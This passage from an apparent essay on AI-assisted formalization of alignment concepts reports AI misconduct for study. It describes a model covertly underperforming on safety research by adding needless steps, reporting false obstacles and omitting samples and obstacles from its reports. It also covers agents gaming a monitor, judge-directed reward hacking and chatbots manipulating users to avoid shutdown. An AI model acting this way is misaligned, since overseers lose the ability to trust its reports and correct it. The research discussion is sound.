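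| Formal language | One model sees both texts | The same, with hints | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |

The hints list harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch, and claimcheck's second model gets them too. The translator doesn't know the request. When the researchers revealed it to the translator, the share of unfaithful texts that the method rejected fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

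On Lean, however, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the unfaithful statements, while the single model with hints caught 95.9%. The average for claimcheck is higher because it accepts many more of the faithful statements, but when a search can always generate more candidates, rejecting a faithful statement does less harm than accepting an unfaithful one. If 1 candidate in 10 were faithful, about 46% of the Lean statements that passed claimcheck would be faithful, compared with 66% for the single model with hints.

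The advantage also shrinks as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91 and 95 when it was just shown both texts, and a variant of claimcheck came within a point of the same model's score with hints. Natural mistakes may also be harder to spot than planted ones. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on Lean statements that AI models had written and people had labelled. Back-translation scored 0.65, against 0.85 for the other method, on a combined measure of misses and false alarms where 1 is perfect.

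*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that turns English statements about Java code into formulas. To check a formula, Monty translates it back into English and uses a model to compare this description with the original request clause by clause. The model looks for clauses of the request that are missing from the description, and for clauses of the description that are not in the request. One request concerned inserting an item at any valid position in a list. A candidate formula covered only positions before the end, so it received a low score for omitting the last one.

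Monty also runs each candidate against the code and returns nothing if no candidate scores well enough. When a small model wrote the formulas for the main set of 416 tasks, 75% of its first attempts were right, compared with 91.6% of the formulas Monty returned. Monty did much worse on 66 requests written to include false or misleading claims about the code. With the small model, only 5 of the 22 formulas it returned were right, and with a larger one, 38 of 62. The researchers think language models are biased towards formulas that look true of the code. A translator with a similar bias might describe an odd definition of honesty as if it were the usual one.

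Both tools compare a formula with a sentence, so they can only find mistakes in formalizing the sentence. If a theorist asks for a definition of a system that "accepts shutdown", and the description reads "the system shuts down whenever someone asks it to", the two appear to match. But a system that persuades everyone not to ask also satisfies both. A full English account of corrigibility would make the comparison stricter, but someone would have to write that account first.

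Back-translation is still useful to a theorist who reads the description herself and compares it with her own sense of the concept. For this to work, the description must not contain the word that the formula is supposed to define. "Every message the assistant sends is true" makes it fairly easy to see that the definition allows misleading truths, while "the assistant is honest" hides this. Names in the code such as `isHonest` could also mislead the translator, so it would be sensible to replace them with neutral ones first.

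### Testing by consequences

With cheap proofs, a theorist can test a definition without relying on a translation. She writes down statements that ought to follow from an adequate definition, and others that ought not to. A prover then tries to prove and to refute each one. Suppose the definition counts an assistant as honest if it never sends a false message, and she lists three statements:

1. An honest assistant never reports that a failed test succeeded.
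2. An assistant that selects true statements in order to create a false belief can be honest.
3. An assistant that never sends any messages is honest.

The prover proves all three. The theorist wanted the first but not the second, so the definition is too weak. The third is less clear, because some people would call an assistant dishonest if it kept quiet about a danger. The prover has shown what the definition implies, but the theorist still has to decide whether she wants it.

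The list of unwanted statements also helps catch a definition of corrigibility that no system satisfies, because such a definition implies that every corrigible system deceives its operators. If the prover can neither prove nor refute a statement, the test is inconclusive, though this should happen less often as provers improve.

Software can generate the most mechanical tests. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe their automatic checkers as the equivalent of unit tests for Lean statements. When a checker finds a risky expression, such as a division, it tries to prove the condition that would make the expression safe. If the proof attempt fails, the checker issues a warning. On one benchmark, a language model then cut the number of warnings from 427 to 277 without discarding any confirmed error.

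Advocates of large investment in machine-assisted theory base much of their case on tests like these. A physicist could try many sets of axioms, and a moral philosopher could see what a principle implies in awkward cases, with a small fraction of the present effort. Cryptographers already combine proofs with intuition and other evidence to decide which unproven assumptions to rely on. Their shared judgment is fallible but better than chance, and the advocates expect that making proofs easier to produce will improve similar judgments in other fields. They accept that such evidence is harder to interpret outside mathematics, and they expect people and AI to make conceptual progress together.

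The history of k-anonymity supports the advocates' argument but also shows a gap in it. The attack that combines data from two hospitals was published ten years after the definition. A modern prover could probably have determined within minutes whether k-anonymous tables stay safe when combined. But someone would have had to ask the question, and anyone who thought of it in 1998 could have answered it by hand. Quick proofs help most when theorists already suspect which consequences matter but lack the time to derive them.

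An AI system can also propose the statements and leave the theorist to mark each one as wanted or unwanted. Marking a hundred statements takes much less effort than inventing them, and the AI may raise cases that she would have missed. But the AI then chooses which statements she sees. If it treats deception as only lying, it may never propose a statement about claims that are true but misleading.

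### Two definitions of "accepts shutdown"

Comparing two definitions relieves the theorist of some of this work, because a prover can look for cases on which they differ. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, discuss a chatbot whose developers trained it to keep people talking for as long as possible. Two of the conditions they consider could each serve as a definition of accepting shutdown:

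```
A:  P(someone requests shutdown and the system stays on) = 0
B:  P(the system shuts down | do(someone requests shutdown)) = 1
```

Definition A depends only on what actually happens. In definition B, the `do` means we suppose someone makes the request, even if the system has acted to prevent it.

It is easy to show that B implies A. If someone makes the request anyway, supposing that they do changes nothing, and the system shuts down. A doesn't imply B, and a prover that looks for a counterexample could return the first chatbot in this table:

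| Chatbot | Meets A | Meets B |
|---|---|---|
| Charms all users out of ever asking, and would ignore a request | Yes | No |
| Charms all users out of ever asking, but would obey a request | Yes | Yes |
| Lets users decide for themselves, and obeys 99 requests in 100 | No | No |
| Lets users decide for themselves, and always obeys | Yes | Yes |

The theorist only has to judge that one chatbot. She will probably decide that a system that would ignore a request doesn't accept shutdown, and reject A. But the second chatbot, which manipulates its users just as much, satisfies both definitions, so comparing them won't bring it to her attention.

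Carey and Everitt exclude most manipulation of this kind by adding two conditions to B. The system must leave its user *vigilant*, meaning that the user requests shutdown whenever it would be better for them, given what they know. The system must also be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down doesn't leave the user worse off on average. Otherwise it could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt call a system that meets all three conditions *shutdown instructable*.

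They compare this with *shutdown alignment*, which requires only that the system shut down whenever that would be better for the user, given the same information. They prove that every shutdown instructable system is shutdown aligned. They show that the converse is false with the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. The chatbot turns itself off exactly when the user would benefit, but it would still defy every instruction if the user came to care only about being obeyed. Someone who had never considered the difference between serving people and obeying them would learn a lot from this example.

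Checking the stronger definition exactly requires a trusted formal account of the user's values, because vigilance and caution both refer to what is good for the user. As Carey and Everitt point out, anyone with such an account could simply build a system to pursue those values. The definition also permits a system to cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because the benefit outweighs the harm. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which a system may resist shutdown for a while or influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it later shuts down.

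When two definitions from one model are equivalent, their agreement is weaker evidence than it was for the definitions of computation, because a model may repeat its mistakes. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model 30 times to specify a program that finds the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returns −1 if there is none. The most common specification, which appeared eight times, allowed the program to return −1 for any list. The correct one appeared five times, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one.

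The proposed remedy builds two small formal languages for each task from fragments of the model's earlier attempts. Each language can express all those attempts, but the same formula has a different structure in each, which makes it harder for the model to repeat a mistake. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

Compared with the best alternative, this method increased the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12% on an easier set of programming tasks and by 43% on a harder one. Only about 50% to 81% of the accepted specifications passed the researchers' tests, depending on the model and the tasks. The method accepted no specifications for 70% of the easier tasks and 91% of the harder ones. The experiments used small, fast models, and the most capable models would presumably do better.

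Disagreement between the two special languages can be informative too. One task is to determine whether any rotation of one word occurs inside another, but its description doesn't mention empty words. When the model wrote the specification directly, 13 of the 22 usable attempts gave "yes" for an empty word and only two gave the main alternative, "no". In one of the special languages, eight of ten attempts gave "no", while in the other all ten gave "yes". The description doesn't determine which answer is right, so the user has to decide, and the disagreement shows exactly which case needs a decision. If a theorist is vaguely uneasy about a definition of corrigibility, a similar disagreement could give her a specific question she can answer.

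### Critics and debate

A single counterexample refutes a definition, so developers could reward an AI system for finding one. A prover can often confirm what the definition implies about a proposed counterexample, which leaves people with one concrete case to judge. They lose little time if the case turns out to be a false alarm, and may save years if it is a real counterexample.

A critic that finds no flaws is harder to interpret. Theorists could estimate its skill by planting flaws in definitions and counting how many it finds, but flaws that people know how to plant may be easier to find than those they have never thought of.

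In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second AI system defends the answer and a person or a weaker AI judges who is right. When an argument is long, one side can split its claim into parts and the other can attack the weakest part. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this can fail, and called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a debater says that a 600-digit number is prime, and supports this with a thousand claims of the form "it has no factor in this range". The opponent can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the claims must be false. But finding out which one would require factoring the number, which may be infeasible. If the opponent picks a range at random, the judge will almost certainly examine a true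 claim and side with the wrong debater. Someone could defend a bad definition of deception in the same way, by dividing all possible cases into a thousand kinds and claiming that none contains a counterexample.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the opponent, or *estimator*, no longer has to find the false claim and only assigns each claim a probability. The *prover*, who made the argument, must then pick one of these probabilities, say whether it is too high or too low, and debate that point. If the estimator gives each of the thousand ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, and treats them as independent, the implied chance that the number is prime is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To restore the argument, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are too low, which is difficult if the prover doesn't know where the factor is either.

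The method can reliably confirm correct answers only when the argument is *stable*, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities hardly change the conclusion. An argument that a definition has no counterexamples is often unstable. In the example, lowering each probability by a tenth of a percentage point reduced the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An honest estimator can still defeat a false argument that is unstable, but the debate may fail to confirm a good definition. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol, but it covers the same class of stable problems, so this limit remains.

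Recent experiments have tested simpler forms of debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI propose solutions to programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker AI judge the result. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, by 14 to 16 points out of 100 with the main prompts. In those pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more correct ones. The critic had no significant effect in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge tended to repeat its opinion without checking it. A single critique was about as useful as a longer exchange.

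These results are encouraging for work on definitions, as a judge can use a prover to check part of what the critic claims. But a critic trained to win can learn to exploit the judge's biases. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7% and held up through many more training steps. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. In early trials, however, critics learned to write at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers solved this by limiting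 critiques to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle point. A theorist could ask for counterexamples that fit in a paragraph, but would risk missing those that need more space.

Debate also seems to help human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which a total of 507 people chose between two claims about unfamiliar technology. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate, but did not improve after they heard from a single AI adviser. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. The human gain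 is real, but guessing would be right half the time, so a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still a weak safeguard.

### When the concept is vague

Each of these experiments used questions with a known right answer, which allowed accuracy to be measured. Elasky and colleagues call it an open hypothesis that their findings extend to less clear-cut subjects. Carro and colleagues reduced ambiguity by requiring each debater to keep to one consistent line of argument. They worried that models trained to be truthful might otherwise reinterpret the wording until both sides were defending nearly the same position. A debate about a definition can't exclude such reinterpretation, because the debaters are arguing over what a word means.

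In the earlier example, an AI volunteers a fact because it expects the fact to persuade its operators not to shut it down. One debater says this is manipulation because the AI chose the fact for its effect, and the other says it is honest advice because the fact is true and relevant. If the judge's concept of manipulation doesn't settle the case, both debaters can make their argument without saying anything false, and the verdict may depend on who argues better. The judge would then think she had found a counterexample, when she had actually decided what the word "manipulation" means.

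A critic that earns a reward for each accepted counterexample has an incentive to look for these cases, since persuasion works best on them. Theorists could let the judge answer "undecided" and reward neither side when it does. They could also show the same case to several judges and vary the order of the arguments. If the verdicts change, the case is probably open, and the theorists can decide explicitly how the definition should treat it. Debate used this way might help people discover where their concept is vague, although none of these experiments tested that.

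### When every system has the same blind spot

Suppose the AI systems that write, translate, compare and criticize definitions have all learned from similar text, and all treat deception as lying. The writer proposes a definition that covers only statements the speaker believes to be false. The translator describes it accurately, and the comparer finds no difference between that description and a request for "a definition of deception". The critic looks for lies that the definition misses and finds none. Another system writes a definition independently, and a prover shows that the two are equivalent. The definition has passed every check, although the shop assistant's true but misleading remark about the new heater is a counterexample to it.

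Much of the evidence about mistakes that AI models share comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

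*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models made most of their shared errors on 46 difficult science questions with high confidence, so users could not have relied on expressions of doubt to spot them. The test was small and exploratory, and some of its comparisons were not statistically significant.

Dai and colleagues studied formal specifications, so their measurements are closer to the problem of definitions. When a model wrote two specifications in the same formal language and both were wrong, they were wrong in exactly the same way 25.2% of the time on the easier tasks and 10.1% on the harder ones. A specification can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so even 10% suggests a strong common tendency. Using two special languages usefully reduced these figures to 21.9% and 5.7%, but most of the shared errors on the easier tasks remained.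 These results are a reason to take seriously the earlier hypothetical example, in which checks that shared half their false passes left only 17% of the passing definitions adequate.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that grade answers, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's combined error:

```
(1/K) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1) · ρ]
```

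where *K* is the number of judges, ε the chance that each one is wrong, and ρ the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no panel of any size is worth more than two. In the study itself, the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote was wrong even though some model had answered correctly.

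A theorist could therefore ask to see every distinct definition and every proposed counterexample, including those that only one system produced. If even one system mentioned the heater, she would recognize the problem at once. This takes more of her time than reading the winner of a vote, and it can't help when all the systems miss the same case. In the legal test, that happened on 1.6% of the questions. Nobody has a comparable figure for deception, because someone would have to know the cases that every system misses in order to count them.

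## How much of the choice current AI systems can be given

Theorists can delegate part of the work of defining honesty or corrigibility and keep the rest. In this table, each arrangement gives an AI system more of the choice than the one above it:

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people do | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving | Proves theorems | Write every definition | The proof checker and their own definitions |
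| Proposing | Suggests definitions | Read every suggestion and choose | Their own ability to recognize an adequate definition |
| Shortlisting | Suggests definitions and discards most of them | Approve one of the rest | The same ability, and the AI's judgment about what to discard |
| Choosing | Selects a definition and proves theorems with it | Use the theorems | That the AI understands the concept, and that this understanding guides its choice |

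### Proving with definitions that people wrote

The Riemann hypothesis proof is an example of proving a given statement, since the statement was already in Lean's library. A January 2025 essay called on alignment theorists to prepare for this kind of proving by agreeing on formal definitions in advance. Capable provers have arrived since then, but theorists still disagree about what corrigibility requires.

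Software can enforce the arrangement. Vergo (2025), in *TAIL*, offers a template for AI-generated Lean proofs and a tool that checks submissions against it. The strict mode forbids new definitions, and a more relaxed mode allows them. In the relaxed mode, someone has to make sure that new definitions appear only inside the proof, where they can't change what the theorem means.

People then have to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which *Asking the Right Question* describes as a much smaller job than following a generated proof. In alignment theory that could still be a lot to understand, because definitions depend on other definitions. Even Pythagoras's theorem needs several layers of definitions, and a definition of honesty would need formal accounts of belief and assertion.

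Definitions written by people can also stay open to dispute for a long time. In 1931 Gödel proved that standard arithmetic, if it is consistent, can't prove its own consistency. The theorem depends on a particular way of expressing "consistent" as a formula. The logician Sergei Artemov argues that the standard formula doesn't capture what David Hilbert meant when he asked for a consistency proof. Using a different reading, Artemov proves the consistency of arithmetic within arithmetic. A proof assistant could check both proofs, but that wouldn't settle which reading Hilbert intended.

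### Two hundred pages in one night

The mathematician Lionel Levine has tried having AI propose open problems, which is close to having it propose definitions. While he was working on *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites other mathematicians into the field, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night. Levine then asked another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed became the starting point for a public collection of more than 100 pages, which Levine announced on a forum.

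In its audit, Sol shortlisted problems rather than just proposing them. Whether a problem is relevant to AI safety depends on what people want from the field, and Sol judged this before other mathematicians saw the list. This does little harm with open problems, because an irrelevant one wastes some mathematician's time and anyone can suggest a correction. But an inadequate definition that passed the same kind of audit could end up in every later theorem about honesty.

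Some problems in the collection leave no definitions to choose. One is to determine how long a certain kind of proof has to be, with the proof system and the measure of length already specified. Another is to determine whether "geometric simplicity" forces a neural network to have a "legible mechanism". The network adds numbers as on a clock face, and the formal version of the problem replaces "legible" with the condition that each useful neuron handles a single wave frequency. This condition is sensible for such a network, because researchers who analyzed trained ones found that they work this way. But proving this would not help much in understanding what makes a language model legible.

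A third problem is to find the right way to extend a definition. Theorists have a number that measures how simple a solution is at the points where training settles, but it isn't defined at the points where training only pauses. Levine writes that "the definition itself is part of the problem". The problem comes with one candidate definition and a theorem to prove or refute, which states that the number rises each time the training error drops. The theorem is a useful test as long as nobody picks a definition just because it makes the theorem true.

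A theorist who lets an AI shortlist definitions can check its judgment by reading some of the ones it discards. Suppose the AI keeps 10 definitions of deception and discards 990, and 50 of the discards are adequate. A random sample of 50 discards would then include at least one adequate definition about 93% of the time. If only five of the discards are adequate, the chance falls to about 23%. She could also mix the sample with the shortlist and rate all the definitions without knowing which ones the AI kept. If she rated the shortlist no higher than the discards, the AI's filtering would have added nothing. A higher rating wouldn't prove that the filtering helped, because the AI might only have learned what persuades her.

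### New concepts and old ones

Wentworth's team works on agent foundations and tries to hand tasks to language models at least once a day. In 2026 he reported that the models were most useful as a better search engine, for finding facts that someone had already established. They could sometimes combine several known facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, and they had become a great help with code. For anything novel they were almost always useless, because they produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

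The mathematical results seem to conflict with this, but they are on problems with definite statements, and Wentworth's team spends much of its time on questions that nobody has stated precisely yet. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, and helped solve long-open problems.

His report is also somewhat dated, since stronger models have come out since then. It mostly describes models older than Fable and Sol, which the team was still testing at the time. Early testing suggested that both had improved at what earlier models already did fairly well.

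Sol's audit of Levine's problems had a more encouraging result in the same field. In 2019 Andrew Critch published a theorem about programs that can read each other's source code. Each program cooperates if it can find a proof, within a maximum length, that the other will cooperate. Critch showed that two copies do cooperate if the maximum is large enough, even though this looks circular because each has to prove something about the other. Sol found a gap in the published proof of the logical result behind this and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the hypothesis in July 2026, and other researchers have proved a version of the theorem in Lean.

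A search engine could not have made this discovery, and the correction changed what the theorem says as well as how to prove it. However, Sol was examining a formal text in which someone else had already defined the programs, the proofs and what it means to cooperate. The discovery is therefore good evidence that current models can find faults in a proposed formalization, but much weaker evidence that they can invent a good one.

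### What agents achieve with a fixed measure

AI agents that repair faults in other models show how much automated research can do when people have already chosen the measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes experiments at Anthropic on ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

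The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark they calculated

```
closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)
```

which is 0 if the training made no difference and 1 if it removed the fault completely. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another would get √(0.64 × 0.01), or 8%, where an ordinary average would give 32.5%. Agents therefore couldn't make up for failing one benchmark by excelling at another. A definition search could combine its adequacy checks in the same way.

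The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues caution that this wasn't a direct comparison. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones, so it partly reflects luck.

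Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. People mainly contributed the measure. They chose the benchmarks and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each before accepting it. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping this division of labour, with people choosing or building the benchmarks and refining the promising methods that agents find.

The agents' success therefore depends on whether people chose good definitions. The study treats deception as "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured". By that standard, the shop assistant's remark about the heater isn't deceptive. A model that learned to replace lies with misleading truths could have counted as repaired. The follow-up audits might not have detected this either, because they targeted the same behaviour as the benchmarks.

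Measures that people choose can also be too coarse. To stop agents from damaging a model's other abilities, the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered its scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Scores for following instructions still fell under the winning methods for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The test had too few questions to distinguish drops of this size from noise.

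A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, although none of these became a winning method. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan. An agent searching for definitions could similarly resubmit a vague definition until a lenient grader accepted it. As a precaution, each agent in the study had to describe its method before seeing any results and could not change the description afterwards. It would help if theorists likewise required an AI to write down what a definition ought to imply before it starts proving anything.

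### Less work under a safety label

An AI that does well on fixed benchmarks may not put the same effort into safety research in general. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on some of their safety projects. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. One project was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published a study of the problem in November, and thezvi quotes it at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

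IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes an experiment using pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The researchers changed only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading list under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no difference.

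To find out why, the researchers removed certain runs and measured the gap again:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without written decisions to hold back | 4.7 |
| Also without any written ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The likely explanation is excessive caution. Some safety research, such as training a model to evade monitoring, resembles the requests that developers train models to refuse. Astra seems to have treated these tasks as questionable and done less of the work without disclosing it. With instructions to be careful, the gap grew by half. The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and widened during training, but OpenAI couldn't identify the cause. According to IT之家, the researchers found no sign of a plan to obstruct safety research in Astra's written reasoning, but couldn't rule out unwritten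 motives.

Work on definitions could easily raise the same doubts. A theorist testing a definition of manipulation needs inventive examples that the definition might miss. An AI that is uneasy about inventing them might offer only mild ones that the definition already covers. Suppose a definition has ten separate flaws, and an AI working at full effort has a 16% chance of finding each. It will miss all ten about 17% of the time. If its chance of finding each flaw drops to 10%, that figure rises to about 35%. So a reduction in effort like Astra's would about double the chance that a bad definition appears flawless.

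Astra also left some test samples out of safety evaluations without clearly explaining why. If an AI left out the most disturbing cases when testing definitions of deception, the definitions that passed might fail on those cases.

A theorist would find it hard to notice any of this. OpenAI could measure the shortfall because each coding task came with a list of items to count. A definition of deception has no such list, and people expect the concept to be hard to define, so a poor attempt looks like an honest failure. OpenAI could also disguise the purpose of a task by renaming things, but a theorist can't replace "deception" with a neutral label, because the AI would no longer know which concept to define.

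She could instead ask for two definitions of deception, one for use in consumer protection law and one for overseeing AI systems. More gaps in the second would be a warning sign, although the two uses might also call for different definitions. Using models from several developers would also help, if they don't all share the same reluctance.

Newer models may still have the problem. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. In definition work, the known obstacle might be a counterexample that the AI has noticed and doesn't mention.

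### Whether trust carries over

Carlsmith's plan for automating alignment research ranks kinds of work by how hard they are to evaluate. The easiest is work whose progress is measured by a number that should go up, as in the Anthropic experiments. Next is research that people can test with experiments or formal proofs, as in ordinary science. The hardest is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith includes the formalization of alignment concepts here, even though the result is mathematics. He thinks people have a rather weak record of judging conceptual work, because disagreements in fields such as philosophy tend to persist.

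Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it and how. Under his plan to automate the experimental work first, the AI would get harder tasks once it had done well on easier ones, but automated researchers could also help people evaluate the process. They could run many experiments on how AI systems behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks people can't, and improve the tools for examining a model's internal workings.

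Those tools could help researchers check an AI's choice of definition. If an AI chose a definition of deception that covers only lies, researchers might find that it internally classifies the remark about the heater as deceptive, and conclude that its choice doesn't reflect its own understanding. But they would first have to find the concept of deception inside the network, and Levine lists what a learned concept is mathematically among the questions that still need work.

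The plan would be circular if people needed a lot of AI help with concepts before they had an AI they could trust to give it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they won't need that much help. He expects that building the first trustworthy automated researcher will mostly require the kinds of experiments people already do. If he is right, a formal definition of honesty can wait until there are better tools for judging one. Theorists who want that definition to build the first trustworthy system can't wait for those tools.

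The evidence on whether trust carries over is mixed. Anthropic's agents found methods that kept working on unfamiliar tests and larger models, but only when they had optimized for several benchmarks rather than one. That experiment tested training methods, so it is weak evidence about whether an agent's judgment carries over to new subjects. OpenAI's experiment is more relevant. Based on Astra's work on the capabilities tasks, one would have expected it to complete 16% of the safety versions, but it completed 10%. Trust failed to carry over even though only the labels had changed, and going from coding to choosing a definition of deception is a much larger change.

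Levine describes an example of how a good record can mislead. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still played competently but headed for the right-hand end. It had learned to move right, and no one could have distinguished this from a goal of reaching the coin by looking at its earlier record. An AI that chooses good definitions whenever experts can check them might likewise have learned to satisfy experts rather than to look for adequate definitions. On concepts like sorting, which experts can check, both goals lead to the same choices.

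Moving the coin in some of the training levels should help. The equivalent for definitions would be to include cases where reviewers initially dislike the adequate answer. Nobody can yet predict how many such cases would be enough. Making this prediction for a one-dimensional version of the coin game is one of the problems in Levine's collection, and it is open even for a network two neurons wide.

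Testing AI systems directly on choosing definitions would be more informative. Theorists could use concepts whose definitions experts settled only after a model's training data ends, so that the model can't remember the answer. There are probably few such concepts, and even if a model chose correctly 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample would also lean towards easy concepts, since those are the ones experts manage to settle.

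Even a modest record of this kind would justify asking a model for more proposals, because people can easily reject a bad one. Letting the model choose definitions would require evidence about concepts that experts haven't settled, which this test can't provide. Theorists would also have to repeat the test for each new model, since they couldn't have foreseen the problem with Astra from Sol's equal effort on both kinds of task.
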